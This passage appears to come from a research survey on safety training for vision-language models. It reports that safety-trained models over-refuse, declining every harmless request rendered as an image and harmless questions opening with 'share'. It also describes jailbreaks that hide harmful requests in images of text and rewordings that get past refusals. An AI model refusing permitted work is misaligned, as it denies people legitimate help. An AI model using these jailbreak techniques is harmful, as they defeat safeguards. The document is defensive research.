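Guo, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *The VLLM Safety Paradox*, reject the forgetting explanation on other grounds. They plotted internal vectors for harmful and harmless instructions. After visual training, the two groups stayed mostly separate when the input was text alone but overlapped when it included an image. These t-SNE plots have the same weaknesses as Gong and colleagues' plots, but they are consistent with the XSTest figures.

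Harmful material in the visual training data explains part of the shift. Llama-Guard, Meta's safety classifier, flagged 247 examples in LLaVA's data. When Zong and colleagues retrained the 7B model without them, the share of harmful XSTest questions it answered fell from 26.5% to 22.5%, still more than twice Vicuna's rate. Chen and colleagues later filtered both stages of LLaVA's training data with a newer classifier and found no benefit on VLGuard's harmful images. The model answered 65.7% of the requests about those images with filtering and 64.3% without it.

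### Training on VLGuard

VLGuard's test set has two harmful parts, one with harmful questions about harmless images and one with questions about images that are themselves harmful. The table shows the share of these questions that each model answered, its FigStep result, and the share of XSTest's harmless typed questions it answered.

| Model and training | FigStep | Harmful question, harmless image | Harmful image | Harmless XSTest questions |
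|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 90.4% | 87.5% | 72.6% | 91.2% |
| Post-hoc | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 80.8% |
| Mixed | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 82.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 92.9% | 80.7% | 55.9% | 85.2% |
| Post-hoc | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 77.2% |
| Mixed | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 84.0% |
| MiniGPT-v2, original | 93.6% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 88.8% |
| Post-hoc | 2.0% | 5.2% | 12.4% | 81.2% |
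| Mixed | 0.0% | 6.3% | 10.2% | 84.0% |

Fine-tuning hardly changed general ability. With post-hoc LoRA training, the 7B model's average score on two visual question-answering benchmarks rose from 61.4% to 62.8%. Three people compared answers to harmless VLGuard questions from before and after fine-tuning, without knowing which was which. They preferred the later answers between 42% and 55% of the time, depending on the model.

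Refusals of typed requests also improved, partly because the models became better at distinguishing harmful requests from safe ones. On XSTest, the 7B model's $d'$ rose from 2.0 to 2.4 with post-hoc training and to 2.7 with mixed training.

The high starting figures depend partly on the scoring, which counted any FigStep reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Guo and colleagues measured 65.6% for the same untrained 7B model. The zeros after training are more reliable, because Llama-Guard, used as a second judge, also found no harmful replies to FigStep from any of the VLGuard-trained LLaVA models. A second judge is useful because keyword scoring can easily miscount harmful replies as refusals. When Guo and colleagues told three models to answer each question and then add an apology, the measured attack success rate on FigStep fell almost to zero.

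Training on typed refusals alone did little to stop the model from answering harmful requests shown as images of text. Zong and colleagues replaced VLGuard with an existing text-only safety set and kept the same 5,000 harmless examples. The share of plain harmful requests that the 7B model answered on a typed benchmark fell from 6.5% to none, but its FigStep rate fell only from 90.4% to 87.0%.

Without the 5,000 harmless LLaVA examples, the share of harmless XSTest questions that the 7B model answered fell from 91.2% to 41.6%, even though VLGuard itself includes about 1,000 helpful answers about photographs. Adding the LLaVA examples brought the share back to 80.8%, and 5,000 text-only examples from another instruction set worked equally well (81.1%). The problem did not show up in the visual question-answering average, which was 61.6% for the model trained without the added examples, so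 a developer who checks only accuracy benchmarks after safety training would miss this kind of damage.

Zong and colleagues also trained on 500 VLGuard images with every privacy example removed. The model still refused all the harmful privacy images in the test set. They interpret this as generalisation to a new kind of harm. That may be right, but a model that had become more inclined to refuse in general would give the same result.

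### What zero successes can establish

Suppose a model has probability $p$ of answering each harmful question. The probability of no answers in $n$ independent questions is $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that is still compatible with a zero, at 95% confidence, comes from setting this to 0.05:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. This is the *rule of three*. Zero successes on FigStep's 500 questions rule out a true rate above about 0.6%. Zero on 50 questions rules out only rates above 6%.

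The bound covers only new questions of the same kind in FigStep's fixed format, which includes the same typed text every time, as Ding and colleagues note. The questions also cluster in ten topics, so they are not fully independent. Zong and colleagues always used the models' most probable next token, so the bound doesn't cover repeated tries with random sampling. Gong and colleagues had found that such repeated tries matter a great deal.

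Testing with harmful questions alone cannot show whether the trained model recognises the harm in a FigStep image or has only become readier to refuse, either in general or whenever it sees this format. Testing with harmless requests in the same format would distinguish these explanations, but Zong and colleagues did not report such a test. Their harmless controls were typed questions and VLGuard's own images, and the models did reasonably well on those.

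### Harmless requests in the FigStep format

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *DREAM*, ran the missing test on harmless requests in FigStep's format. They had GPT-4o rewrite 50 FigStep headings as harmless ones, such as steps for making soap at home, and checked the results by hand. They then turned the new headings into images exactly as FigStep does. GPT-4o judged whether each reply to these images opened with a refusal, and whether each reply to the 50 original images was harmful. *DREAM* also uses MOSSBench, a set of harmless image questions that look risky.

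| Model and training | Harmful FigStep answered | Harmless FigStep-style refused | MOSSBench refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 62% | 0% | 2.0% |
| VLGuard | 0% | 100% | 82.0% |
| DREAM | 8% | 4% | 16.3% |
| InternVL2-8B, original | 54% | 0% | 4.7% |
| VLGuard | 0% | 100% | 67.7% |
| DREAM | 12% | 0% | 27.3% |
| InternVL2-26B, original | 50% | 0% | 8.3% |
| VLGuard | 0% | 100% | 79.3% |
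| DREAM | 8% | 6% | 21.0% |

All three VLGuard-trained models refused all 50 harmless images. By the rule of three, the true refusal rate for harmless requests in this format is probably above 94%. Because the models refused these images whatever the words meant, the zero on FigStep is no evidence that they recognised harmful words in a picture. The typed XSTest results didn't reveal this problem, and neither did VLGuard's own test. On that test's harmless questions, the trained LLaVA beat GPT-4V's answers 24.7% of the time, up from 18.8% for the original LLaVA.

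*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse failure in guardrails, the separate classifiers that screen a model's inputs. Two text-only guardrails blocked none of 100 harmful requests rendered as images and none of 200 harmless ones, because they never received the images. Zhang and colleagues measure discrimination as the share of harmful inputs blocked minus the share of harmless inputs blocked, which was zero for both guardrails. It is also zero for the VLGuard-trained models on FigStep-style images, because they refused 100% of the harmful images and 100% of the harmless ones.

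Training might settle on refusing everything in this format because the model represents harmful and harmless images almost identically. When two inputs are represented that way, training the model to refuse one will usually make it refuse the other. An experiment in *Attention Misses Visual Risk* paired one typed question, about how to make the object shown, with photographs of harmless and dangerous objects. Inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, the vectors for the two groups were hard to separate, and a written safety reminder pushed both groups towards refusal. The experiment used photographs, not images of text, but Gong and colleagues saw a similar overlap between harmful and harmless FigStep images in two of their three models.

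The rows for Liu and colleagues' own method, also called DREAM, matter as much as the VLGuard rows. DREAM started from VLGuard's images and questions but replaced the answers. A larger VLM first listed the risks in each example, checking the typed instruction, any other typed text, the picture and any words inside the picture separately. It then wrote a reply that named the risk and offered safe help. The model being trained learned from these replies, mixed with 5,000 general examples, and then went through three rounds of preference training. In each round it wrote 20 replies per question, and the larger VLM scored them on whether they identified the listed risks and on overall quality. Training then made the best reply more probable relative to the worst.

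The resulting models answered 8% to 12% of the harmful FigStep images and refused 0% to 6% of the harmless ones. Training on images that very likely included no rendered requests can therefore still teach a model to refuse harmful rendered requests while refusing few harmless ones. These estimates are rough because each percentage is based on 50 images. A rate of 8% is four images, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 19%. Liu and colleagues compared the two training stages only on a different benchmark, so it is unclear whether the new answers or the preference training contributed more to these results. DREAM also raised LLaVA's refusals of harmless requests on MOSSBench from 2% to 16.3%.

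Other work also changes the training answers to limit over-refusal. *SafeCoT* (2025) trains models to give a short reason before refusing, and reports fewer refusals of harmless requests. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) balances the refusals with harmless examples answered by the model itself, which keeps the helpful half of the training data close to the model's existing behavior. Its evaluation includes 600 harmless controls but not FigStep.

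### Refusals that depend on the first word

Chen and colleagues found a more specific shortcut in VLGuard's typed questions by counting their opening words. More than 80% of the harmless questions began with "What", probably because GPT-4V wrote them as questions about the contents of an image. Every question that began with "Share" was paired with a refusal. The opening word therefore helped predict the target answer even though it has little to do with harm, which is an example of a *spurious correlation*.

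To test whether the trained models relied on a question's opening word, Chen and colleagues reworded the harmful questions in VLGuard's test set to open with the word typical of harmless training questions. The 7B LLaVA with mixed training answered 0.23% of the original questions (1 of 442) and 54.98% of the reworded ones. When they reworded harmless questions to open with "share", its over-refusal rate rose from 4.48% to 91.76%. For example, it refused a request to share what kind of drink a picture shows. LLaVA without safety training refused 0.36% of harmless questions with either wording, so the safety training had caused the over-refusal.

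The two headline figures allow different numbers of tries. The 54.98% figure allows three rewordings per question and counts a success if any of them works, while the over-refusal figure allows only one. With one rewording, the trained model answered 24.66% of the harmful questions, still a large increase from 0.23%. Some of the increase might come from easier phrasing in general, since the untrained model's rate also rose, from 64.3% to 74.4%. But rewordings that did not begin with the chosen word had little effect on the trained model, which suggests that the word itself was the main cause.

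Further checks also showed that the shortcut was in the typed words. Replacing "what" with a blank in the harmful questions made refusal more likely, and blanking "share" in the harmless ones made it less likely. Adding noise, blur or colour changes to the images barely affected the results, with the success rate after rewording staying between 54% and 55%. In contrast, a string of characters optimised by computer to break LLaVA's refusals raised the trained model's rate only to 5.5%, also with three tries. A model can therefore resist a sophisticated attack and still rely on a shortcut that the attack doesn't use.

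FigStep connects these results to requests shown as images of text, because it puts the harmful words in the image. Chen and colleagues probably used 50 FigStep questions, since every figure they report for it is a multiple of 2%. Rewording raised the attack success rate from 0% to 20% for LLaVA-1.5-7B with mixed training, and from 0% to 28% with post-hoc training. For the LoRA versions, the rate rose from 0% to 40% and 36%, respectively. The rewording presumably changed only the harmless typed instruction. If so, at least a fifth of the refusals depended on the wording of that instruction.

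This may also explain why the VLGuard-trained models refused harmless FigStep-style images. FigStep's typed instruction opens differently from most of VLGuard's harmless questions, and it is identical for harmful and harmless images. A model that associates the familiar opening with safety and other openings with harm would refuse both. Sending Liu and colleagues' harmless images with a reworded instruction and counting how many refusals disappear would test this, but neither study reports doing so. The opening word can't be the whole explanation, since most FigStep refusals persisted after the rewording.

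The trained models also refused more often in general. On harmless questions from SPA-VL, the larger preference dataset, over-refusal was 14.7% for the original LLaVA and 68.7% after mixed training on VLGuard, even without rewording. After the same training, the rate was only 4.5% on VLGuard's own harmless questions, which were made by the same process as the training set, so testing on them hid most of the increase in over-refusal.

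### Unlearning harmful answers

Chen and colleagues argue that the refusal labels cause the problem and that training should not use them. They propose *unlearning*, which trains a model away from harmful answers instead of towards refusals. It keeps the objective above but replaces the loss on unsafe examples. They adapted two methods from work on language models.

The first, *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), scrambles what happens inside the model. Each unsafe example $x$ is a harmful question joined to a harmful answer that the original model gave. If $M_\theta(x)$ is the model's activation vector at a chosen layer, the loss is

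$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\bigl[\lVert M_\theta(x) - c\,\mathbf{v} \rVert_2^2\bigr],$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is a random vector and $c$ is a scaling constant (not the refusal threshold), which they set to 10. Training moves the activations for harmful material towards an arbitrary point, so the later layers have little meaningful to work with. Chen and colleagues applied this to layers 4, 5 and 6. A matching term for harmless examples, $\lVert M_\theta(x) - M_{\text{ref}}(x) \rVert_2^2$, keeps their activations close to those of the original model.

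The second method, *negative preference optimisation* (NPO), works on the output. Let $r = \pi_\theta(x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the trained model's probability on an unsafe example divided by the original model's. The loss is

$$\ell_u = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\Bigl[-\tfrac{2}{\beta} \log \sigma(-\beta \log r)\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_u}\Bigl[\tfrac{2}{\beta} \log\bigl(1 + r^\beta\bigr)\Bigr],$$

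where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Lowering $r$ lowers the loss, but the push weakens as $r$ falls. With the $\beta$ of 0.6 that they used, the gradient with respect to $\log r$ is 1 at the start of training and about 0.12 once the probability has dropped a hundredfold. A loss that simply rewarded ever lower probabilities would keep pushing at full strength and could wreck the model. Even so, Chen and colleagues found that the unlearning losses alone often made VLMs unstable, so they added the ordinary fine-tuning loss on harmless examples to both methods.

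The table shows LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after the rewording, with three tries for the harmful requests and one for the harmless questions.

| Training | VLGuard, harmful answered | VLGuard, harmless refused | FigStep, harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% → 90.3% | 0.4% → 0.4% | 62% → 86% |
| Mixed | 0.2% → 55.0% | 4.5% → 91.8% | 0% → 20% |
| Post-hoc | 0.2% → 46.8% | 2.7% → 90.8% | 0% → 28% |
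| NPO | 2.5% → 12.9% | 2.5% → 11.7% | 6% → 12% |
| RMU | 1.3% → 10.2% | 1.3% → 7.6% | 4% → 10% |

Unlearning does slightly worse than training on refusals with the original wording and much better after rewording. That advantage is far too large to be chance on VLGuard but less certain on FigStep, where unlearning's 10% to 12% is five or six questions out of 50, against 10 to 14 for the models trained on refusals. The difference is wider for the LoRA versions, at six to eight questions against 18 to 20.

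Chen and colleagues sorted the replies to the original wording of VLGuard's harmful questions into three kinds. Most of the RMU model's safe replies were not refusals.

| Training | Harmful | Irrelevant | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3% | 30.1% | 5.7% |
| Mixed | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| NPO | 2.5% | 46.4% | 51.1% |
| RMU | 1.3% | 94.0% | 4.8% |

The RMU model refuses slightly less often than the untrained one. Almost all of its replies fail to address the question, a category that, under the automatic judge's instructions, also includes vague, badly written and nonsensical replies. These replies keep harmful information from the user, but they don't decline the request and explain why.

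It also makes the over-refusal figures hard to interpret. An irrelevant reply doesn't count as a refusal, so a model that answered every harmless question with nonsense would have an over-refusal rate of zero. RMU's 7.6% could therefore understate how often the rewording spoiled a harmless request. Accuracy on a standard visual question-answering benchmark fell only from 78.5% to 77.0%, so the problem can't be widespread for ordinary questions. It would be most likely to appear with harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, and for those Chen and colleagues report only refusal rates.

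Unlearning doesn't use refusal labels, but its data is still imbalanced, because most of the harmless VLGuard examples it preserves begin with "what". A model can therefore use the first word to guess whether an example is one it should preserve or scramble. The smaller increases that still occur after rewording, from 1.3% to 10.2% for RMU and from 2.5% to 12.9% for NPO, are consistent with a weaker version of the same shortcut. Balancing the opening words across harmful and harmless questions would address this with either kind of training.

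Chen and colleagues report no results for their unlearned models on harmless requests in the FigStep format. The low FigStep rates of 4% and 6% are therefore ambiguous in the same way as VLGuard's zero. The models may be responding to harmful words in the picture, or they may handle every picture of text badly.

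## Whether training on typed text alone is enough

Typed safety data is plentiful and takes little compute to train on, while harmful requests with images are scarce, so it would be convenient if a VLM could learn all its refusals from text. Supporters argue that it can because the language model writes the answer whatever the user sends, so teaching it not to write harmful answers should cover every kind of input. Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in 2024 and concluded that typed data is enough. But in a control experiment by Zong and colleagues, fine-tuning on typed refusals left FigStep's success rate at 87.0%. Later critics also argue that the tests favouring typed data are too easy.

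### Gradient-ascent unlearning

Chakraborty and colleagues used a simpler form of unlearning than RMU or NPO. Each harmful example has a request $x_h$, a harmful answer $y_h$ and a refusal $y_r$, such as "I cannot assist with this". If $\ell(x, y)$ is the negative log-probability of answer $y$ to request $x$, the loss is

$$L = -0.5\,\ell(x_h, y_h) + \ell(x_h, y_r) + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(p_0(\cdot \mid x_n)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_n)\bigr).$$

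The minus sign on the first term makes training raise the loss on the harmful answer, which is why the method is called *gradient ascent*. The second term is ordinary refusal training. The third is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model's predictions $p_\theta$ and the original model's predictions $p_0$ on a harmless request $x_n$. It is zero when the predictions match and grows as they differ more.

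The first term has no lower bound. Each time the probability of a harmful token falls a hundredfold, $\ell$ rises by $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ and the total loss drops by 2.3. Unlike NPO's gradient, this term's gradient doesn't fade as the probability falls, so the method relies on the other two terms and a short training run to keep the model working.

Gradient ascent also trains the model at every point in a harmful answer. Refusal training mostly teaches a model how to begin its reply, and a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to continue it. Unlearning makes the next harmful token less likely even halfway through the answer. In one of Chakraborty and colleagues' examples, the unlearned model read out the heading of a FigStep image about forged identity documents, then called the activity illegal and stopped.

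### Typed data against image data

Chakraborty and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B and its successor, LLaVA-1.6-7B, adjusting only a small set of weights added to the language model. They trained the text-only version on harmful questions and answers from the text dataset PKU-SafeRLHF and harmless questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They trained three other versions on harmful requests with images, taken from either FigStep or JailBreakV-28K, and harmless questions about photographs.

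They tested all the versions on two image attacks. The first, Jailbreak in Pieces, puts the harmful content in a picture, often of dangerous objects, and pairs it with a general typed instruction about the picture. The second is the 280-entry portion of JailBreakV-28K. The table gives the attack success rates for LLaVA-1.5-7B, as scored by the Llama Guard classifier.

| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV-28K | Hours |
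|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 75.7% | 37.5% | |
| Unlearning on typed text | 6.0% | 7.5% | 1.8% | 2.2 |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep | 15.1% | 61.1% | 38.2% | 13.7 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.1% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 14.7 |
| Fine-tuning on JailBreakV-28K | 9.8% | 7.9% | 6.8% | 14.3 |

Text-only unlearning did best on every test and took about a sixth of the time. The pattern was the same on LLaVA-1.6, where text-only unlearning cut the success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces attacks from 54.9% to 2.1%. The JailBreakV-28K results are weaker evidence about images than the Jailbreak in Pieces results, because most of JailBreakV-28K consists of typed jailbreaks with an image attached.

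Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that training with images adds nothing, but their design can't establish this. Only the typed version combined unlearning with broad data, while the image versions used either unlearning on a single attack format or plain fine-tuning on varied attacks. They don't report results for unlearning on JailBreakV-28K, the obvious comparison, or for fine-tuning on the typed data, which would show whether gradient ascent was needed. In the published version, *Can Textual Unlearning Solve Cross-Modality Safety Alignment?* (Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues, 2024), they acknowledge that their image attacks covered less harm than their typed data and may have biased the comparison.

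### Why fine-tuning on FigStep did so little

Chakraborty and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak FigStep results. The first is that FigStep covers a narrow range of harms, and this coverage matters more than whether a dataset has images. The second is that the model memorises the training prompts. They suggest this happens because fine-tuning abruptly pushes the model towards a refusal that is far from what it would have written. Gradient ascent first makes the model less likely to give the harmful answer, so it can more easily learn to refuse in a general way.

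If the fine-tuned model had memorised its training images, it would at least refuse those images. In a test of this, reported in an appendix, three volunteers scored replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Typed requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 92.0% | 53.8% |
| Unlearning on typed text | 1.9% | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep | 26.9% | 32.7% | 30.8% |
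| Unlearning on FigStep | 5.2% | 16.2% | 4.6% |
| Fine-tuning on JailBreakV-28K | 4.0% | 19.2% | 16.5% |

The model fine-tuned on FigStep still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of images from the set it had trained on, which suggests that it learned too little. Memorising the training images, or learning a shortcut based on FigStep's layout, would have produced near-perfect refusal on them.

The benefit of this training also appears to spread further when replies are scored by hand. Fine-tuning on FigStep cut the success rate of Jailbreak in Pieces by 59 points by the volunteers' count, compared with 15 by Llama Guard's. The volunteers' percentages are rough, because each volunteer scored 252 replies, or only about 17 per figure if they were evenly divided. Still, the conclusion that fine-tuning on FigStep barely helps against other attacks depends on the scores of one automatic judge.

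Using more varied training data helped more than changing the training method, according to Llama Guard's scores on Jailbreak in Pieces. Switching from fine-tuning to unlearning on the same FigStep images improved the score by 33 points. Keeping fine-tuning but switching to the more varied JailBreakV-28K improved it by 53 points, bringing the model level with one trained by unlearning on typed text. So ordinary fine-tuning can generalise when its data is varied enough.

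*VLSBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares fine-tuning with an unlearning method based on NPO. Both methods were used to train LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same typed examples. On MM-SafetyBench questions with the key phrase drawn in an image, 62.4% of the fine-tuned model's replies were safe, compared with 56.9% for the model trained with unlearning. This is evidence against a general advantage for unlearning, although NPO is not the same as gradient ascent.

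### Two opposite results on FigStep

Text-only unlearning reduced FigStep's hand-scored success rate from 53.8% to 5.7%, while Zong and colleagues' text-only fine-tuning reduced it only from 90.4% to 87.0%. Zong and colleagues scored responses by counting refusal phrases, which explains part of their higher starting rate but not the difference in outcome. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) repeated the unlearning with the same loss and weights on LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, three VLMs that connect images to the language model in different ways. They also counted refusal phrases, and found that the FigStep rate fell below 5% on all three models, including a drop from 86% to about 1% on LLaVA.

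The harmless training examples may matter more than the choice between fine-tuning and unlearning. Zong and colleagues mixed their typed refusals with 5,000 examples from LLaVA's own visual training data, which consists largely of questions about pictures with helpful answers. Because the requests to be refused never came with an image and the images almost always came with an answer, a model could fit this mixture by refusing only when there is no image. Chakraborty and colleagues' text-only training contained no images, so it could not have taught this pattern. This explanation is untested, but repeating Zong and colleagues' run with typed harmless examples in place of the visual ones would test it directly.

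The term "text-only" also covers different training setups. Ding and colleagues attached all-black images to their typed examples, so a model trained on them sees an image with every refusal, although the image is empty.

A low FigStep rate could also come from a general readiness to refuse. Neither Chakraborty and colleagues nor Balaji and colleagues report testing harmless requests in FigStep's format, which is how this problem was found in the VLGuard-trained models. Balaji and colleagues did compare LLaVA's internal activations before and after training, on a scale where 1 means no change. For harmful images, the similarity stayed at 0.95 even though the FigStep rate fell sharply. They infer that training changed the model's final decision but barely changed how it represents images. However, a lower threshold for refusing all requests would produce much the same result. This is a concern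 because *SafeEraser* (2025) reports that unlearning methods often make multimodal models refuse harmless questions. Its added loss term cut that refusal rate by 79.5% on LLaVA.

Gradient ascent can also damage the model. When Hu and colleagues ran Chakraborty and colleagues' method on LLaVA-1.5-7B, at least 90% of the replies on each safety test were safe, but the model's scores on two general benchmarks, MME and MM-Vet, fell to zero. The model had begun to repeat itself, and a harm classifier counts gibberish as safe. The rerun was more aggressive than the original, updating every weight for three passes through the data. With their lighter training, Chakraborty and colleagues saw no loss on visual questions (68.2% correct before, 68.5% after), but those questions need only a word or a phrase. In the published version, LLaVA-1.5's longer answers about images fell from −0.31 before unlearning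 to −0.48 after, as scored by a model of human preferences, while LLaVA-1.6's score stayed at 0.96.

### When the typed question gives the harm away

Hu and colleagues object to the tests themselves. They argue that in many multimodal safety benchmarks the typed question already states the harm shown in the picture, so a model can refuse without looking. They call this *visual safety information leakage*. Formally, let a judge $J$ label the typed text $T$ and image $I$ together as unsafe. Leakage occurs when

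$$J(T, I) = J(T) = \text{unsafe},$$

that is, when the text alone earns the same label.

A version of Llama Guard that accepts images judged requests from four benchmarks, with and without their images. On SafeBench, FigStep's test set, it flagged 54.8% of the image-text pairs, and in 54.4% of all pairs it also flagged the text alone. The difference was under one point on all four benchmarks. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that ignored the images would produce no difference at all. When Hu and colleagues later checked the same classifier on replies to image-dependent questions, it caught only 5 of 100 unsafe replies. With GPT-4o, which interprets images better, the typed text still gave away most of the harm, and the largest difference was 5 points, on SafeBench (75.2% against 70.2%).

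These percentages can't be right for FigStep as an attack, because its typed instruction is the same neutral sentence for every picture, and a judge reading only that sentence should flag almost nothing. Hu and colleagues very likely paired the pictures with typed questions that name the harmful activity. One example they print pairs a SafeBench picture with a typed question about smuggling. They found that text-only fine-tuning raised LLaVA's safe replies on SafeBench from 50.6% to 96.4%, but this is therefore weak evidence about FigStep and doesn't contradict Zong and colleagues' 87.0%. Leakage also can't explain the drop that Balaji and colleagues found, provided they kept FigStep's neutral instruction.

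MM-SafetyBench is a more direct test of this question because it replaces the key phrase in the typed text with a picture of that phrase. Hu and colleagues tested models trained on typed refusals and models trained on VLGuard, measuring the share of replies that GPT-4o-mini judged safe.

| Model and training | Question fully typed | Key phrase drawn |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, original | 46.3% | 19.7% |
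| Typed refusals | 67.4% | 62.4% |
| VLGuard | 74.9% | 95.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, original | 53.0% | 20.4% |
| Typed refusals | 71.7% | 55.2% |
| VLGuard | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, original | 61.8% | 27.8% |
| Typed refusals | 71.1% | 74.4% |
| VLGuard | 97.0% | 96.0% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that training with images works better here, and in the right-hand column it clearly does. They suggest that the typed data lacked the phrase "the image shows", which recurs in the benchmark's questions. But the difference between the two columns is more relevant to this dispute. Text-only training shrank it from 27 points to 5 on the 7B LLaVA and eliminated it on Qwen2-VL. Only the 13B LLaVA kept a sizeable gap, 17 points, down from 33. What these models learned from typed text mostly carried over to words drawn in images, but they hadn't learned to refuse very much, even when the whole question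 was typed.

In the VLGuard rows, both LLaVA models were about 20 points safer when the phrase was drawn than when the user typed it. A model reacting to the words should do about equally well on both, so the gap would fit models that react to pictures of text. VLGuard-trained models had also refused every harmless FigStep-style image in Liu and colleagues' test.

### Requests that need the image

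To remove the leakage, Hu and colleagues built VLSBench, a set of 2,241 picture-question pairs in which the typed question is harmful only in combination with the picture. In one, the picture shows drugs and syringes and the user asks how much to use for fast results. GPT-4o labels replies as safe if they refuse or warn about the risk.

The original LLaVA-1.5-7B gave safe replies to 6.6% of these requests. Fine-tuning on typed refusals raised the rate to 14.0%, and VLGuard raised it to 21.3%. Preference training on SPA-VL isolates the effect of the images more cleanly, because it was done once with the images and once with the same questions and answers but no images. The rate reached 27.0% with images and 14.0% without them.

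On Qwen2-VL-7B, though, training on typed refusals raised the share of safe responses on VLSBench from 13.8% to 67.4%, compared with 78.4% for training on VLGuard, which includes images. Images seem to have added much less for this better base model. These results don't include matching harmless requests, so part of either gain may come from the model refusing more requests in general.

I would not carry these numbers over to rendered requests.

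VLSBench shows that training on typed text leaves models weak at recognising when a photograph makes a harmless question dangerous, which takes an inference about the scene. FigStep exposes a different weakness. Its requests are written out in the image, so once the model has read the words, its language model has roughly the same sentence it learned to refuse in training.

### New wordings after text-only unlearning

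The strongest evidence against relying on typed data comes from the same study that replicated its success. Balaji and colleagues tested their three text-trained models on new typographic images about topics covered in training. The images came in 11 styles, including direct requests, role-play, academic phrasing, disguised wording and other languages.

| Model after text-only unlearning | Replies without a refusal phrase | Replies Llama Guard judged unsafe |
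|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 69.2% | 16.3% |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 57.7% | 19.2% |
| IDEFICS-9B | 64.4% | 39.4% |

Balaji and colleagues describe this as recovering 58% to 69% of the harmful behaviour, which takes the first column at face value. Many replies without a refusal phrase are useless to an attacker. The second column probably errs the other way, since in their own comparison with human readers, Llama Guard missed 74% of the unsafe replies from unlearned models. The truth most likely lies between the columns, well above the near-zero rates on FigStep. (They give the number of images as 90, but the percentages fit 104 better.)

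It is unclear how much of this is due to the pictures. The new images changed the wording as well as the form, and Balaji and colleagues don't report how the models handled the same wordings when typed. Some styles might have got past the models' refusals as typed text too. They also compare only unlearned models on these images, so the size of the improvement over the original models is unknown.

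Balaji and colleagues' remedy, CrossInf, still trains on typed text but uses a small sample of images to choose which parts of the language model to train. It estimates how strongly each part links the typed examples to the image examples, then trains only the highest-scoring 10%, 30% or 50%. Llama Guard flagged no unsafe replies to the new images from the best version of each model, but they picked those versions by their results on the same images. On IDEFICS, 98.1% of replies contained no refusal phrase when they trained a tenth of the parts, compared with 3.8% when they trained half. Llama Guard flagged none of the replies as unsafe in either case, so the version with a tenth trained was probably producing harmless nonsense.

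Their experiments do support the premise behind text-only training. When they reversed the setup, unlearning on harmful images and testing on typed requests, training only the image encoder or only the connector never changed the results. Training the language model did, but on LLaVA it still left 13.9% of typed requests with unsafe answers, so training on image data alone isn't enough either.

*SEA* (2025) takes another route between the two camps. It optimises artificial vectors to stand in for an image and trains the model on them together with typed safety data. The model is therefore trained to refuse with its image input filled, without anyone having to collect harmful pictures.

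Typed data appears less effective in research on unlearning facts, as opposed to harmful behaviour. *CLEAR* (2024) found mixed results from text-only unlearning of details about invented people, and *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) found that unlearning with images carried over to typed tests better than unlearning with text carried over to image tests. Balaji and colleagues found the opposite for harmful requests. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) suggests a possible explanation. It found that unlearning spread evenly across text and images when it used the form in which the model had first learned the fact, but unevenly when it used the other form. A VLM presumably learned most of what it knows about fraud or malware from text, which would favour typed unlearning for those topics.

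## Objectives that make a rendered request look like its typed twin inside the model

When a model learns to refuse harmful requests from typed text, the refusal often carries over only partly to requests shown as images. A more direct approach is to find where the model's internal representations of a rendered request and its typed twin diverge, and reduce the difference. Most of this work adjusts a single internal score that tracks refusal. Training the model to give both versions the same answer is simpler, but researchers have hardly tried it for safety.

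### The refusal direction

Each layer of a language model produces a vector, called an activation, for every token. The activation at the last input token is especially informative because the model has by then read the whole request and is about to answer. D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, collect these activations for harmful typed requests that the model refuses and for harmless ones that it answers. The *refusal direction* at layer $\ell$ is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

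$$d^\ell = \mu^\ell_{\text{refused}} - \mu^\ell_{\text{answered}}, \qquad \hat d^\ell = \frac{d^\ell}{\lVert d^\ell \rVert}.$$

The score of any input with activation $h$ is its projection onto that direction, $\langle h, \hat d\, \rangle$.

Suppose activations had only two numbers instead of several thousand. If refused requests average $(1.5, 2)$ and answered ones average $(-1.5, -2)$, the difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $\hat d = (0.6, 0.8)$. Projected onto $\hat d$, the two averages score 2.5 and −2.5. A typed request to forge a doctor's note, with activation $(1, 2)$, scores $0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 2.2$, close to the refused average. If its rendered twin has activation $(-1, 0)$, it scores −0.6, which is closer to the answered average. A defence could try to raise the rendered request's score.

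In earlier work on text-only models, suppressing this direction removed refusals, so the score is more than a by-product of the decision.

### How an image moves the score

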